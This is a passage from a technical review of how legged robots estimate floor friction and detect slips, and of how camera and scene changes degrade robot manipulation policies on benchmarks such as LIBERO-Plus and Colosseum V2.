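Suppose the true μ is 0.19, the current estimate is 0.8 and the leg pushes with a force ratio of 0.3. The real foot slides, but the foot in the model holds because 0.3 is below 0.8. Lowering the estimate to 0.7 produces the same wrong prediction. Since μ has no effect on the prediction here, the estimate stays at 0.8 while the robot slips.

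Kim and colleagues solve this by softening the contact rule. With N as the normal force and F as the sideways force, the exact rule is

slip speed × (μ²N² − F²) = 0

Either the foot is still or the sideways force is at its limit. They replace the zero with a small positive number ρ, which gives

slip speed = ρ / (μ²N² − F²)

Under the softened rule, a foot that should hold creeps slightly, and it creeps faster as its margin of grip shrinks. In units where N is 1, with F at 0.3 and ρ at 0.05, the creep is 0.09 when μ is 0.8 and 0.31 when μ is 0.5. Lowering the estimate of μ therefore moves the predicted motion towards the slide that happened. The softened rule supplies only the direction of the adjustment, and the predictions still use the exact rule.

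They tested the method on recordings from HOUND, a robot dog that walked back and forth between a floor with a μ of 1.0 and powdered acrylic boards with a μ of 0.19. They tried 20 starting estimates of μ from 0.05 to 1.0. With the smoothed gradient, the estimate fell to a low value on the boards even when it started high. Without it, the estimate often stayed too high, especially when it started far from the true value.

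Smoothing makes no difference while the real foot holds, because the model's foot holds too and the prediction error is zero apart from noise. The friction update multiplies that error by the gradient, so a better gradient still leaves the update at zero.

The method therefore ignores data without slip. Its published settings imply that sliding feet must average about 0.29 metres per second before the estimate changes. After half a second without enough sliding, the estimate resets to a default of 0.8. On the grippy floor, 0.8 is therefore an assumed value, while the measured value was 1.0. A controller that relied on the estimate could enter a cycle where the robot slips, slows down, stops slipping and, half a second later, walks as if the floor were dry.

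*LLA-MPPI* (Jung, AL-Sunni and colleagues, 2026) adapts without using gradients. It runs many simulators in parallel, each with different physical settings, and compares their predictions with the robot's latest movements. The controller plans with the simulator that has the lowest recent error. The set already includes a simulator with low friction, so the controller can switch to it as soon as its predictions fit a slip better than the others'.

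Across four simulated tasks, this method succeeded in 97.5% of trials, against 98.5% for a controller given the true settings and 74% for the best competing method. The hardware tests changed the robot's load, disabled a leg or had the robot push an increasingly heavy box, but did not change the floor. Jung and colleagues note that candidate simulators can become indistinguishable when the robot's motion doesn't reveal their differences. The controller then keeps the simulator it was using.

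### Finding smaller slips

A robot could get evidence about friction earlier by causing a small slip on purpose. The legged robot in *Contact Surface Estimation via Haptic Perception* (2020) stands on three legs and explores a surface with the fourth. It starts with a high friction estimate and lowers it if the foot slips. Under Coulomb's law, the ratio of sideways force to normal force at which the foot slips doesn't depend on the load, so the robot can press lightly with little risk to its balance. *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning* (2025) applies the same principle to whole movements, choosing commands that reveal unknown quantities through the robot's motion.

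Testing every tile this way would make crossing a kitchen very slow, and a biped would have to balance on one leg each time. Miki and colleagues suggest that a robot could probe the ground when its uncertainty is high, but a damp patch it hasn't detected wouldn't raise that uncertainty.

Sensors in the foot can detect slips that joint sensors don't pick up. *Soft Surfaced Vision-Based Tactile Sensing for Bipedal Robot Applications* (2026) points out that ordinary force sensors measure the total force and torque on a foot but don't show whether it is about to slip. The biped in the study had soft silicone soles whose deformation was imaged from inside, showing how the sideways load spread across the sole. Its balance was demonstrated on a tilting platform.

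SlipSense, built by Liu and colleagues, went further and detected slips during walking. Each foot pad contains eight pressure sensors and a motion sensor set in rubber. The pad weighs 65 grams, compared with 51 for the robot's original foot. One network converts the pressure readings into forces. A second network, an autoencoder, learns to compress and reconstruct 50-millisecond stretches of foot motion and changes in sideways force.

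The autoencoder trains only on steps with good grip, which suits a rare event like slipping because nobody has to collect examples of it. It reconstructs familiar contacts well and unfamiliar ones badly. The system reports a slip when the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold that 99.5% of normal readings stay below. Other unfamiliar contacts could also trigger a report, and Liu and colleagues tested the method only on hard, uniform surfaces with one gait.

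They tested it on a Unitree Go1 robot dog trotting at up to 0.3 metres per second between a laboratory floor (friction coefficient μ of about 0.8) and a lubricated vinyl sheet (about 0.1). Motion-capture cameras recorded the true movement of one front foot over more than 200 steps, and any movement above about 15 millimetres counted as a slip. The comparison method reported a slip whenever the foot speed calculated from the joints and body motion was too high.

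| Detector | Accuracy | Average size of the 30 smallest slips detected |
|---|---|---|
| Foot speed | 69.3% | 80.8 ± 35.6 mm |
| SlipSense, forces only | 73.7% | 20.7 ± 4.2 mm |
| SlipSense, motion sensor only | 83.9% | 37.3 ± 15.5 mm |
| SlipSense, both | 85.9% | 24.1 ± 6.4 mm |

The foot-speed method missed small slips and raised many false alarms on the dry floor because its speed estimate was noisy. When SlipSense used only forces, it often misclassified the impact of landing as a slip.

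The average of 24.1 millimetres is a best case, because it covers only the 30 smallest slips that the system classified correctly. It measures the size of those slips, not how far the foot had moved when the system detected them. The system was 85.9% accurate, so it misjudged about one step in seven. Liu and colleagues have not yet connected the system to the robot's controller, so nobody knows how many falls it would prevent.

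### Five policies on a slippery floor

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, compared five ways of preparing a biped for conditions beyond its ordinary training. They used TRON 1, a 19 kg robot with point feet, and tested it on a slippery floor and with a 15 kg load. The five methods were:

- **Narrow randomisation**, with friction coefficients from 0.4 to 1.2 and loads of up to 3 kg.
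- **Wide randomisation**, with coefficients from 0.05 to 1.5 and loads of up to 20 kg.
- **Rapid Motor Adaptation**, trained on the same wide ranges, with an estimate of the conditions from recent motion.
- **System identification**, which estimates the friction or load from about 30 minutes of recordings in the test condition, then trains a policy in a simulator with those settings.
- **A learned dynamics model**, which uses the same recordings to improve a network that predicts the robot's next state, then trains the policy inside that network.

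For the slippery floor, the researchers set μ to 0.25 in a simulator that none of the policies had trained in. The robot received a new walking command every 10 seconds for 1,000 seconds, and its score was the share of the 100 commands it carried out without failing. The table gives averages and standard deviations over three training runs.

| Method | Success at μ = 0.25 | Success with 15 kg load |
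|---|---|---|
| Narrow randomisation | 53.7 ± 13.1% | 3.3 ± 2.3% |
| Wide randomisation | 0% | 0% |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation | 94.7 ± 5.1% | 70.0 ± 25.9% |
| System identification | 0% | 96.0 ± 6.1% |
| Learned dynamics model | 98.7 ± 1.2% | 97.3 ± 1.2% |

The robot trained with wide randomisation scored zero even though its training range included the test floor. It stayed stable by crouching deeply and walking on its knees, which Dai and colleagues counted as failure because the task required upright walking. This score doesn't mean it fell more often than the robot with the narrow policy, which slipped and fell on about half the commands. The crouch may have come as much from training with heavy loads as from training on slippery floors, since both ranges were wide.

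Rapid Motor Adaptation, trained on the same ranges, kept the robot upright, which is good evidence for using recent motion. It came within four percentage points of the learned dynamics model and followed the commanded speed almost as closely, with a typical error of 0.28 metres per second compared with the learned model's 0.27. Three training runs are too few to say that the learned model is better on this floor. But the simulated floor was slippery throughout, so the robot could learn from its first few steps and use what it learned for the rest of the 1,000 seconds. The test didn't include the step from a dry floor onto a wet one.

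System identification estimated the friction coefficient at 0.89 when the true value was 0.25, and the policy trained for 0.89 failed on every command. The same method did very well with the heavy load, probably because extra weight changes the forces in every step, while low friction shows only when a foot slides. A step that didn't slip at 0.25 wouldn't have slipped at 0.89 either, so recordings of those steps fit both values equally well. Dai and colleagues blame the biased estimate for the failure but don't test what caused the bias.

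The learned dynamics model has no friction coefficient that could be set incorrectly. It predicts the robot's tilt, rotation, joint angles and joint speeds from the last 16 steps, and training corrects those predictions directly against the recordings. But it can make confident errors about movements the recordings don't contain. A model trained on recordings from a single policy predicted steady walking for another policy that collapsed immediately in the physics simulator, so the researchers used 20 different policies to collect the recordings. Errors also accumulate during an imagined run. A robot trained on two-second imagined runs succeeded in 93.6% of slippery-floor trials in a separate simulated test, but one trained on 20-second runs succeeded in only 12.6%.

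On hardware, Dai and colleagues compared only the narrow policy and the policy adapted with the learned model. On an oiled plastic sheet, the robot failed all five trials with the narrow policy and succeeded in all five with the adapted one. This difference is unlikely to be luck (p ≈ 0.008 by Fisher's exact test), though five successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 45%. Dai and colleagues did not test the other three methods on the oiled sheet, so the experiment can't show whether the learned model beats Rapid Motor Adaptation on a real floor.

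The adapted policy also needed about 30 minutes of walking data from the oiled surface beforehand. A robot that crosses an unexpected damp patch in one second collects only 1/1,800 as much. Kumar and colleagues say even three to five minutes may be impractical, because a robot that can't yet handle a surface would keep falling on it. Dai and colleagues list safer data collection as future work.

Training directly on the robot is no faster. *SLowRL* (Daneshmand, Omar et al., 2026) reduced the time and the number of falls by adjusting only a small part of the policy, but its real-world training still lasted up to 60 minutes and relied on motion-capture cameras. Methods like these suit lasting changes, such as a permanently polished lobby or a new type of sole, but can't help with an unreported spill. Rapid Motor Adaptation needs no data from the new floor and can start adjusting as soon as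 a foot slides, but how far the foot slides depends mostly on the gait the robot was already using.

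## Seeing a hazard before touching it

A robot with a camera can detect a damp patch while it still has time to change its gait. At 0.8 metres per second, a patch two metres ahead is two and a half seconds away, which is enough time for several shorter, slower steps. A controller that reacts only after the robot starts to slip has a few tenths of a second to respond.

Even an imprecise warning is useful. In the earlier example, the brisk gait fails on the 1% of floors that are damp and the careful gait doesn't. Suppose a camera system recognises 80% of damp floors, raises a false alarm on 10% of dry ones, and switches the robot to the careful gait at every warning. The average score is then 0.993, compared with 0.99 for the brisk gait alone and 0.95 for the careful one. The robot falls on 0.2% of floors instead of 1%. False alarms do little harm because they only slow the robot down.

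### Why appearance is a poor guide to grip

Friction depends on two surfaces and whatever lies between them, but a camera records only the top of the floor. In the tile measurements described earlier, one semi-polished tile lost most of its grip under rubber when wet, while another lost almost none. Polish, clear ice or a little fine dust can also change a surface's grip while barely altering its colour or pattern. Prajapati, Trivedi and colleagues warn in *Spectral Signature Mapping from RGB Imagery for Terrain-Aware Navigation* (2025) that image-based systems may mislabel ice on asphalt for this reason.

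In *Material Recognition CNNs and Hierarchical Planning for Biped Robot Locomotion*, Brandão, Minami Shiguematsu and colleagues (2016) note that people judge slipperiness from texture, shine and visible water, but they too are poor at estimating friction coefficients. They cite a 2006 study by Joh and colleagues, which concluded that shine is not a reliable cue.

An image can therefore narrow the range of likely friction values but can't settle on one.

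### Recognising the material and looking up its friction

Brandão and colleagues built this uncertainty into their method. First, a neural network gives every pixel a probability for each of 14 classes, such as wood, ceramic or grass. The system then looks up how friction varies within each class. To compile those figures, the researchers loaded the robot's foot with 1.5 kg and measured the largest friction force five times on each surface, using at least three surfaces per material. They fitted a normal distribution to the results. For each pixel, the system combines the two:

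p(μ | image) = sum over materials of P(material | image) × p(μ | material)

Finally, the planner finds the value that friction has a 95% chance of exceeding and allows only steps that need less friction than that. The last column of the table gives this value, calculated from the published means and spreads, for a pixel whose material is certain.

| Material | Mean μ | Standard deviation | μ exceeded with 95% probability |
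|---|---|---|---|
| Ceramic | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.89 |
| Carpet, rug or mat | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| Wood | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.68 |
| Marble | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.58 |
| Grass | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.37 |

The researchers gave cloth, paper, sand, snow and water a value of zero without measuring them, because the robot could not walk on them safely. Even a small chance that a surface is one of these materials can therefore change the plan. If a pixel is 97% likely to be ceramic and 3% likely to be cloth, the planner uses a value of about 0.87. If the chance of cloth rises to 10%, the value drops to zero and the planner avoids the spot.

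They tested the system on WABIAN-2, a human-sized humanoid, on a floor made partly of wood and partly of grippy flooring that looked like ceramic tile. The planner's values were only 0.1 for the wood and 0.4 for the tiles, presumably because the network classified the materials with low confidence. The robot kept mostly to the tiles. When someone laid a T-shirt on them, the network recognised cloth and the robot walked round it over the wood. A depth camera could easily have missed something so thin. The one-metre trip took 63 seconds instead of 60.

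However, this system would probably fail on the loose mat in the kitchen. It puts mats in the same class as carpets, and that class has a high and very consistent friction value. That value is for friction between the sole and the mat, but the mat slides because there is little friction between it and the floor.

The damp patch is a problem too, because every surface in the study was dry. Ceramic has the highest friction in the table, so the planner would treat a damp kitchen tile as one of the safest places to step. But in the measurements described earlier, rubber on one wet ceramic tile had a μ of only 0.15. Brandão and colleagues suggest separate labels for wet and dry versions of each material. That would help if the network could recognise the water, but the wet tiles in those measurements ranged from 0.15 to 0.58, so a single label for wet tile would still cover surfaces with very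 different friction.

The network also had few examples of rare materials to learn from. Of the 7,791 images in its dataset, only 173 contained snow and 46 contained sand, and it trained on 60% of the set. On the rest, it labelled 79% of pixels correctly, but its accuracy averaged over the classes was only 48%. It has no class for unfamiliar surfaces, so it must divide the probability among the materials it was trained on. If it labels safe floor as water with high confidence, the planner may find no route. Brandão and colleagues propose that a remote operator correct the label in such cases.

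Prajapati and colleagues tried to extract more information from the image by predicting how strongly a surface reflects light at 1,550 wavelengths. Their network learned to do this from photographs paired with spectrometer readings, and a second network converts the predicted spectrum into a friction coefficient. The system runs about five times a second and passes the lowest coefficient in view to the controller. In 1,000 simulated trials, a robot dog stayed upright in every trial with these estimates and in 79% with a fixed coefficient of 0.5.

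Each material in that simulation had its own texture, so the test did not include floors that look alike but differ in grip. The predicted spectrum can't distinguish such floors, because it contains no information about the floor beyond what is in the photograph. On turf, which was absent from training, the predicted spectrum had the right shape but was consistently too high or too low overall.

### Footholds as labels

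A robot can also collect friction labels with its own feet. In *Identifying Terrain Physical Parameters from Vision*, Chen, Frey and colleagues (2024) start in simulation, where a robot dog walks over ground with random shape, friction and stiffness. From the equivalent of 18 hours of walking, a network called the physical decoder learns to estimate the friction and stiffness under each foot, using one second of proprioception and the height of the ground around the feet. On new simulated walks, its friction estimates were off by an average of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.21 for the decoder of Miki and colleagues.

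The image network then learns during a real walk:

1. The physical decoder gives each foothold a friction and a stiffness value.
2. The software finds that foothold in images recorded before the robot reached it, and attaches the values to those pixels.
3. A small network learns to predict the values from image features, which a pre-trained network called DINOv2 computes for each pixel. Training continues at about two rounds per second as the robot walks.
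4. The small network predicts friction and stiffness for the whole of each new image, including ground the robot has not reached.

The same network learns to reconstruct the image features of places where the robot has stepped. It reconstructs unfamiliar features badly, so the system marks its friction predictions as unreliable where it sees them. In the indoor test, the area it marked as reliable matched a hand-drawn outline of the floor fairly well, with an overlap of 82% of their combined area.

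That test used 22 images of a walk onto a whiteboard covered in water. In one image, the predicted friction coefficient averaged 0.22 on the whiteboard and 0.60 on the floor around it. To check the predictions, Chen and colleagues replayed the robot's movements in simulation with ten friction settings. The simulation best matched the real movements with coefficients between 0 and 0.2 for the whiteboard and between 0.3 and 1.0 for the floor. Measured against those ranges, the average error was 0.03 on the whiteboard and zero on the floor. The zero is weak evidence of accuracy because any value from 0.3 to 1.0 counted as correct.

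A whiteboard stands out from a floor even when it is dry. Chen and colleagues do not report testing a dry one, so their network may have learned to recognise the board rather than the water. Prajapati and colleagues' hardware test has the same weakness. Their robot dog walked from rubber onto a whiteboard coated with cooking oil. It stayed up when it used friction estimates from the camera, but slipped and failed when it used a fixed friction value.

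### Too few labels from slippery ground

Self-labelling works best on the ground a robot walks on most. For their replay test, Chen and colleagues used 220 short stretches of walking on the floor without slipping but only 18 of slipping on the whiteboard, because slips were rare. The experiment was set up to make the robot slip, so a robot doing housework would collect far fewer examples of slipping.

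The shortage gets worse once the robot acts on its predictions. If the network wrongly predicts that a shiny dry tile is slippery, the robot avoids the tile and never takes the step that would correct the mistake. If it wrongly predicts good grip on a damp tile, the robot steps there and can get a correct label only if it slips.

Some labels from slippery ground are also wrong. When a foot doesn't slip, the robot can infer only that there was enough friction for that step. In simulation, Chen and colleagues' decoder estimated a friction coefficient (μ) of about 0.6 on ground where the true value was 0.95, because the feet never slipped. On damp tile, its estimate would probably be too high if the robot stepped gently enough not to slip.

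Suppose a robot takes ten steps on damp tile with a μ of 0.25. It slips on two, which get the correct label, and holds on eight, which get 0.6. A network that minimises squared error would learn to predict the average for damp tile:

(2 × 0.25 + 8 × 0.6) / 10 = 0.53

That is more than twice the true value. The more gently the robot walks, the safer damp tile appears in its data.

*TACOS* avoids this error by recording what the foot did, with no attempt to estimate friction. Because the robot's position estimator assumes that a foot on the ground stays still, a foot that slips or sinks produces a mismatch between the joint readings and the estimated foothold. The score for a step is the largest mismatch:

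instability = largest position mismatch during the step / 8 cm

To test this score, the researchers took an ANYmal robot dog to a pile of logs, a slippery 45° slope and an ice rink partly covered with carpet. Two people examined video of the feet frame by frame and judged 275 of 1,716 footholds unstable. This 16% share was high because the researchers had sought out bad ground. The score picked out the unstable footholds with an average precision of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the best earlier method. Random guessing would get 0.16 and a perfect detector 1.

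An image network then learned to predict the scores from 7,543 images of outdoor walks. On three walks kept out of training, the rank correlation between predicted and actual instability was about 0.55, where 1 would mean that the network ranked every foothold correctly. Adding the scores of the robot's last few steps raised it to 0.69. The gain was largest, from 0.37 to 0.61, on the walk where images alone had done worst. Recent steps help because nearby ground tends to be similar, so they would help least with a single damp patch on a dry floor.

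The scores also depend on the gait. A slow robot may stay stable on a damp tile where a faster one would slip, so a network trained on the slow robot's steps would underestimate the danger to the fast one.

In a forest, *TACOS* guided the robot dog along a 50-metre route that included mud, plants and fallen branches. A map based on shape alone showed the mud as smooth ground and the plants as a barrier, whereas the learned map identified both correctly. Each map was used for only one run. Neither the forest runs nor the training walks tested whether the network can recognise a film of water indoors.

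### Asking a vision-language model

A model trained on both text and images can use general knowledge, such as the fact that oil is slippery, without training on physical contact with oil. *Friction-Aware Safety Locomotion for Wheeled-legged Robots using Vision Language Models* (Peng, Baek and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o in this way. The system compares a photograph of the floor with 129 reference images of 43 surfaces and with 94 written friction values, such as the one for wrought iron on wrought iron. It then sends the photograph and the closest matches to GPT-4o, which returns a friction coefficient.

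On the reference images, GPT-4o's friction estimates were slightly less accurate than those of a network trained on those images alone. But when the researchers put oil or water on a surface, GPT-4o lowered its estimate, while the trained network rated an oily surface as grippier than a dry one. Peng and colleagues describe GPT-4o's estimates as imprecise but good enough to tell whether a floor is slippery. Ten estimates for grass averaged 0.59 with a standard deviation of 0.18, so a single estimate can be far off.

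A separate policy, trained in simulation with deliberate errors in the friction value, then adjusts the robot's speed. The researchers tested it on a wheeled inverted pendulum, a pole that balances on a wheel. The policy completed all 17 trials, while a conventional controller without a friction estimate completed 12 of 14. Both failures came on wood with the slipperier wheel, where the conventional controller had only two trials. The overall difference could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.20 by Fisher's exact test). None of the surfaces listed for these trials was wet, so the most promising result, the response to water and oil, comes from photographs alone.

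In simulation, overestimates made the robot aggressive and more likely to fall, while underestimates made it cautious and less accurate. This supports Brandão and colleagues' choice to plan with a low estimate instead of the average.

GPT-4o took about five seconds per estimate, and the tea-carrying robot would walk four metres in that time. Newer models may be faster and more accurate. The system also returns a number for any surface, however unfamiliar, and has nothing like Chen and colleagues' mask to flag unreliable estimates.

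Delay matters less when a model helps build the simulator instead. *QuadVerse* (2026) uses a language model to estimate the friction coefficient of each type of terrain for a 15 kg robot dog with rubber feet. For areas prone to slipping, it then adjusts the coefficient by replaying walks recorded in the real place. This could make slippery areas in a training simulator more realistic, but only for places where a robot has already walked.

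### When a flat floor looks like a hole

Water can also spoil the robot's measurements of the floor's shape. Many depth cameras project an infrared pattern and calculate distance from how the pattern appears to one or two image sensors. A shiny surface can reflect the pattern away, which leaves a gap in the depth image, or distort it so that the camera matches the wrong points and reports a false distance. Time-of-flight cameras measure how long light takes to return, so they also lose readings when a polished floor reflects the light elsewhere.

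Reflections can also make a floor look deeper than it is. In a mirror-like floor, a lamp 2.5 metres above the surface appears to be 2.5 metres below it, and a walking robot could mistake the reflection for a hole. If the robot measures a distance that is too short, it may detect a false obstacle and lift its foot high or change direction on a wet floor, where it most needs a gentle step.

*Indoor Obstacle Discovery on Reflective Ground via Monocular Camera* (Xue, Chang and colleagues, 2023) compared three types of sensor on reflective floors. *Bootstrap Perception Under Hardware Depth Failure for Indoor Robot Navigation* (Pushparaju, Mattam and Arab, 2026) measured how much depth data a time-of-flight camera lost in a university corridor with polished floors and glass. *Reliability-Guided RGB-D Sensor Fusion for Glare-Resilient Navigation Costmaps* (Tsai, 2026) tested an active-stereo camera,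 which projects a pattern and views it with two cameras, at three levels of glare.

| Sensor | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Structured light (Kinect v1) | Large gaps in the floor | Xue and colleagues |
| Stereo (RealSense D455) | Completely wrong depth | Xue and colleagues |
| Active stereo (RealSense D435) | Bad readings: 1.2% without glare, 18.5% in mild glare, 45.2% in severe glare | Tsai |
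| Time of flight (Orbbec Femto Bolt) | 45% of pixels invalid on average, 78% in the worst stretch | Pushparaju and colleagues |
| Single-beam lidar | Unaffected | Xue and colleagues |

The percentages are not directly comparable. Pushparaju and colleagues counted any reading beyond five metres as invalid, so some of their losses may come from the length of the corridor rather than reflections. Tsai's *Reliability-Guided Depth Fusion for Glare-Resilient Navigation Costmaps* (2026) covers the same glare study but describes the three percentages as missing depth, whereas the first paper describes them as wrong depth. The surfaces were polished floors, glossy tile and glass, and neither study reports separate figures for a wet floor.

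Lidar did best, but a single-beam lidar scans only one horizontal plane and misses anything lower, such as a cable or the edge of a mat. Xue and colleagues expect a 3D lidar to work on reflective floors too, at a much higher price.

The same researchers also found a way to identify reflections with an ordinary camera. As a robot moves, a point on the floor shifts by a predictable amount between images, while a reflection shifts as if it were below the floor. Their system calculates the floor's expected shift from the robot's own movement, so reflections don't affect the calculation. It assumes the camera stays at a constant height above a flat floor, but a walking robot's camera moves up and down with every step.

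### Discounting unreliable depth

A robot can fill the gaps in a depth image with estimates or leave them empty. Pushparaju and colleagues fill them with a network that estimates relative depth from a colour image, and use the camera's remaining good readings to convert the estimates into metres. In recorded data from the corridor, this put 55% more obstacle area on the map than lidar alone. But about half of the added obstacles that disagreed with the lidar map were in free space.

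Tsai leaves doubtful areas empty. A small network takes the colour image, the depth image and the change in depth since the last frame, and gives every depth reading a reliability between 0 and 1. Its training targets come from five successive depth images, aligned using a separate lidar. Real surfaces stay in place as the camera moves, while most false ones shift. The target for each reading is

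reliability = exp(−|measured depth − reference depth| / normal error at that distance)

At two metres the normal error is about 1.8 cm, so a reading 2 cm off gets a reliability of about 0.33 and one 5 cm off gets about 0.07. The map excludes readings with a reliability below 0.3 and weights the rest by their reliability. An excluded reading neither adds nor clears an obstacle, so missing depth never counts as free space.

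In severe glare, a wheeled robot using this method reached its goal in 96 of 105 trials, compared with 28 of 98 when the map accepted every reading. Collisions fell from 14 to 1. The map wrongly showed 1.8% of the real obstacle area as free, up slightly from 1.2%. With two networks that filled in missing depth, the robot reached its goal in 72% and 82% of trials, but the networks missed 8.4% and 6.5% of the obstacle area.

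This is strong evidence for wheeled robots that steer around furniture and walls, but walking requires finer measurements. Even after filtering, the depth error in severe glare was typically 8 cm, which is larger than the 5 cm height differences that Han and colleagues' humanoid relied on detecting. A legged robot could walk without using its depth camera, but then it would not see stairs.

Tsai says the method can still miss obstacles when most of the view is unreliable, as with wet floors, large mirrors and glass façades. The robot therefore slows from 0.5 to 0.15 metres per second when more than 40% of the image is unreliable. That might protect it on a flooded floor, but a small damp patch fills too little of the image to trigger the slowdown. A sudden gap in the depth data for an otherwise well-measured floor might be a useful warning of water, but polished dry tile produces similar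 gaps, and none of these studies tests the idea.

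## How scene changes defeat robots that handle objects

A robot that crosses the kitchen without slipping still has to put the tea down and pick up the next cup. It usually learns to do this from recorded demonstrations, and small changes to the scene can make it fail. For example, a camera may be five degrees out of line, the cup may be on the other side of the sink, or the arm may start from an unusual position.

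### What demonstrations leave open

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before Acting*, write the objective of imitation learning in a form that simplifies to

minimise over π: average over demonstrations of Σ error(π(images so far, instruction), demonstrated movement)

The formula contains the movements but not the reasons for them. If the camera never moved during recording and the cup always stood beside the sink, a policy could match the demonstrations by working out where the cup is relative to the gripper. It could also associate a white shape in one part of the image with one arm movement, or repeat a memorised reach. All three give the same low error.

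The last two rely on incidental features, details that stayed constant in the recordings but have nothing to do with the task. If a camera one metre from the cup turns 5°, the cup appears to move about 9 cm (1 m × tan 5°). A policy that sets the arm's position from the cup's position in the image would then close the gripper about 9 cm to one side of the cup.

*Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026) points out that popular benchmarks usually keep each object within a fixed or narrow region, so a policy can succeed by learning where objects normally are. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (2026) uses a small probe network to look for shortcuts and finds one in LIBERO, a widely used set of 40 simulated tasks for a single robot arm.

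A missed grasp also leaves the arm somewhere the demonstrators never went, so the recordings contain no movement that leads back. Suppose a policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each step and never recovers. Over T steps, it spends on average about

εT²/2 steps off course

as long as εT is small. With ε at 1 in 1,000 and 100 steps, that is about 5 steps. If the policy could correct each mistake within one step, the figure would be 0.1. Doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples the time off course, because mistakes have more chances to occur and more time to do damage.

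Real policies sometimes recover from errors, so this is a worst case. But a moved camera affects every step of the task. If it raises ε, the chance of an error at each step, from 0.1% to 1%, the share of 100-step attempts with at least one error rises from 10% to 63%.

### Seven kinds of change in LIBERO-Plus

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, took ten models that do well on LIBERO and changed one thing at a time:

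- the position, distance or angle of the main camera
- the arm's starting joint angles
- the wording of the instruction
- the lighting
- the textures of the room and table
- the sharpness of the images, with blur or fog
- the layout, by adding objects or moving the target

The table gives success rates for six of the models. OpenVLA-OFT is a faster and more accurate version of OpenVLA, and its last row is for a version without the robot's wrist camera.

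| Model | Unchanged | Camera | Starting pose | Lighting | Background | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 1.1% | 4.1% | 4.4% | 25.3% | 31.6% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 79.6% | 78.5% | 70.4% |
| π0-fast | 85.5% | 66.4% | 24.8% | 73.0% | 67.7% | 70.3% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 59.1% | 80.0% | 34.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 85.8% | 92.4% | 77.1% |
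| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3% | 16.8% | 43.7% | 68.2% | 92.5% | 72.3% |

None of the ten models had a success rate above 66.4% with a changed camera or 50.3% with a changed starting pose. Some of the changes were large, although Fei and colleagues call them modest. The camera could move to twice its normal distance or swing up to 75° around the scene, while a slight knock would produce only the mildest of these shifts. The changes in starting pose, which moved the joints by a combined 0.1 to 0.5 radians (about 6° to 29°), are easier to imagine in ordinary use.

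The wrist camera explains part of the pattern. Only the main camera moved in these tests, so a policy with a wrist camera still had one familiar view. Removing the wrist camera from OpenVLA-OFT cut its success rate under camera changes from 59.7% to 16.8%. A second view is not always enough, though. π0 also takes several images, and its success rate still fell to 15.8%.

To test how much the policies used each camera, Fei and colleagues replaced its images with black frames. With every camera blacked out, success fell almost to zero. With only the main camera blacked out, three models still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of attempts. The wrist camera's close-up view therefore provides much of the information for a grasp, and it changes little when the room lighting does. That helps explain why OpenVLA-OFT lost 11 points under new lighting with the wrist camera and 27 without it.

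The layout tests give the clearest sign that the models memorised positions. Adding unfamiliar objects to the table reduced success only slightly for five of the models, so their policies could ignore clutter, but moving the target object reduced success sharply.

A robot can even rely on the scene instead of the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks when Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction, but its success rate dropped nearly to zero when they asked for a different object in the same scene. When told to pick up the butter, the robot picked up the alphabet soup, as it had in training.

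Fei and colleagues also retrained OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 simulated recordings with varied scenes. Success under camera changes rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but under changed starting poses it rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The new recordings varied the camera but not the starting pose, so training on one kind of change evidently did little to help with another.

### When two things change at once

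Fei and colleagues also measured whether two changes together do more harm than their separate effects would suggest, and called the difference the compositional gap. Let s₀₀ be the success rate with neither change, s₁₀ and s₀₁ the rates with one change each, and s₁₁ the rate with both. Dividing each by their sum S gives the share of successes that falls in each case. The gap is the covariance of the two changes among those successes:

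gap = s₁₁/S − [(s₁₀ + s₁₁)/S] × [(s₀₁ + s₁₁)/S]

Multiplying this out gives a simpler expression:

gap = (s₁₁s₀₀ − s₁₀s₀₁) / S²

The gap is therefore negative when s₁₁ is less than s₁₀s₀₁/s₀₀. If a new camera position preserves 59% of the original successes and a new background preserves 88%, the two together should preserve 52% (0.59 × 0.88). A lower percentage means that the changes interact.

The team ran 2,000 trials of OpenVLA-OFT for each of six changes and for each of the 15 possible pairs of those changes. The expected rates below follow from the published single-change rates and the model's 97.1% success rate on unchanged scenes.

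| Pair of changes | Expected success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and background | 50.6% | 37.7% |
| Background and image noise | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| Camera and lighting | 48.4% | 39.7% |
| Camera and starting pose | 23.1% | 19.1% |
| Lighting and layout | 60.7% | 57.2% |

All 15 pairs did worse than expected, by 3 to 13 percentage points, and the interaction was statistically significant for 12 of them. Changing the background alone does almost no harm (85.8% success), but it hurts performance when the camera has also moved.

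Still, most of the drop in success rate comes from each change's separate effect. Even if the six changes did not interact, applying them all together would cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate to about 9%.

### Colosseum V2 and the check on hardware

*Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of tasks, 28 in simulation, from lifting a cube to threading with two arms, under 19 perturbations. Eleven alter the appearance of the scene or the camera's position, four alter the instruction, and three alter the objects' sizes or starting positions. The last applies all the changes at once. Colosseum V2 doesn't test pairs of changes, so unlike LIBERO-Plus, it can't distinguish interactions between changes from a simple accumulation of their separate losses.

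The study compared two policies. ACT is a small network trained from scratch on 100 demonstrations per task. π0.5, the successor to π0, was first trained on web images and robot recordings, then on the same demonstrations.

| Average decrease in success | ACT, one arm | ACT, two arms | π0.5, one arm | π0.5, two arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual changes | 28.6% | 29.1% | 7.7% | 9.9% |
| Randomised object positions | 21.8% | 40.9% | 12.9% | 51.4% |
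| Reworded instruction | 0.3% | 0.6% | 19.2% | 24.0% |

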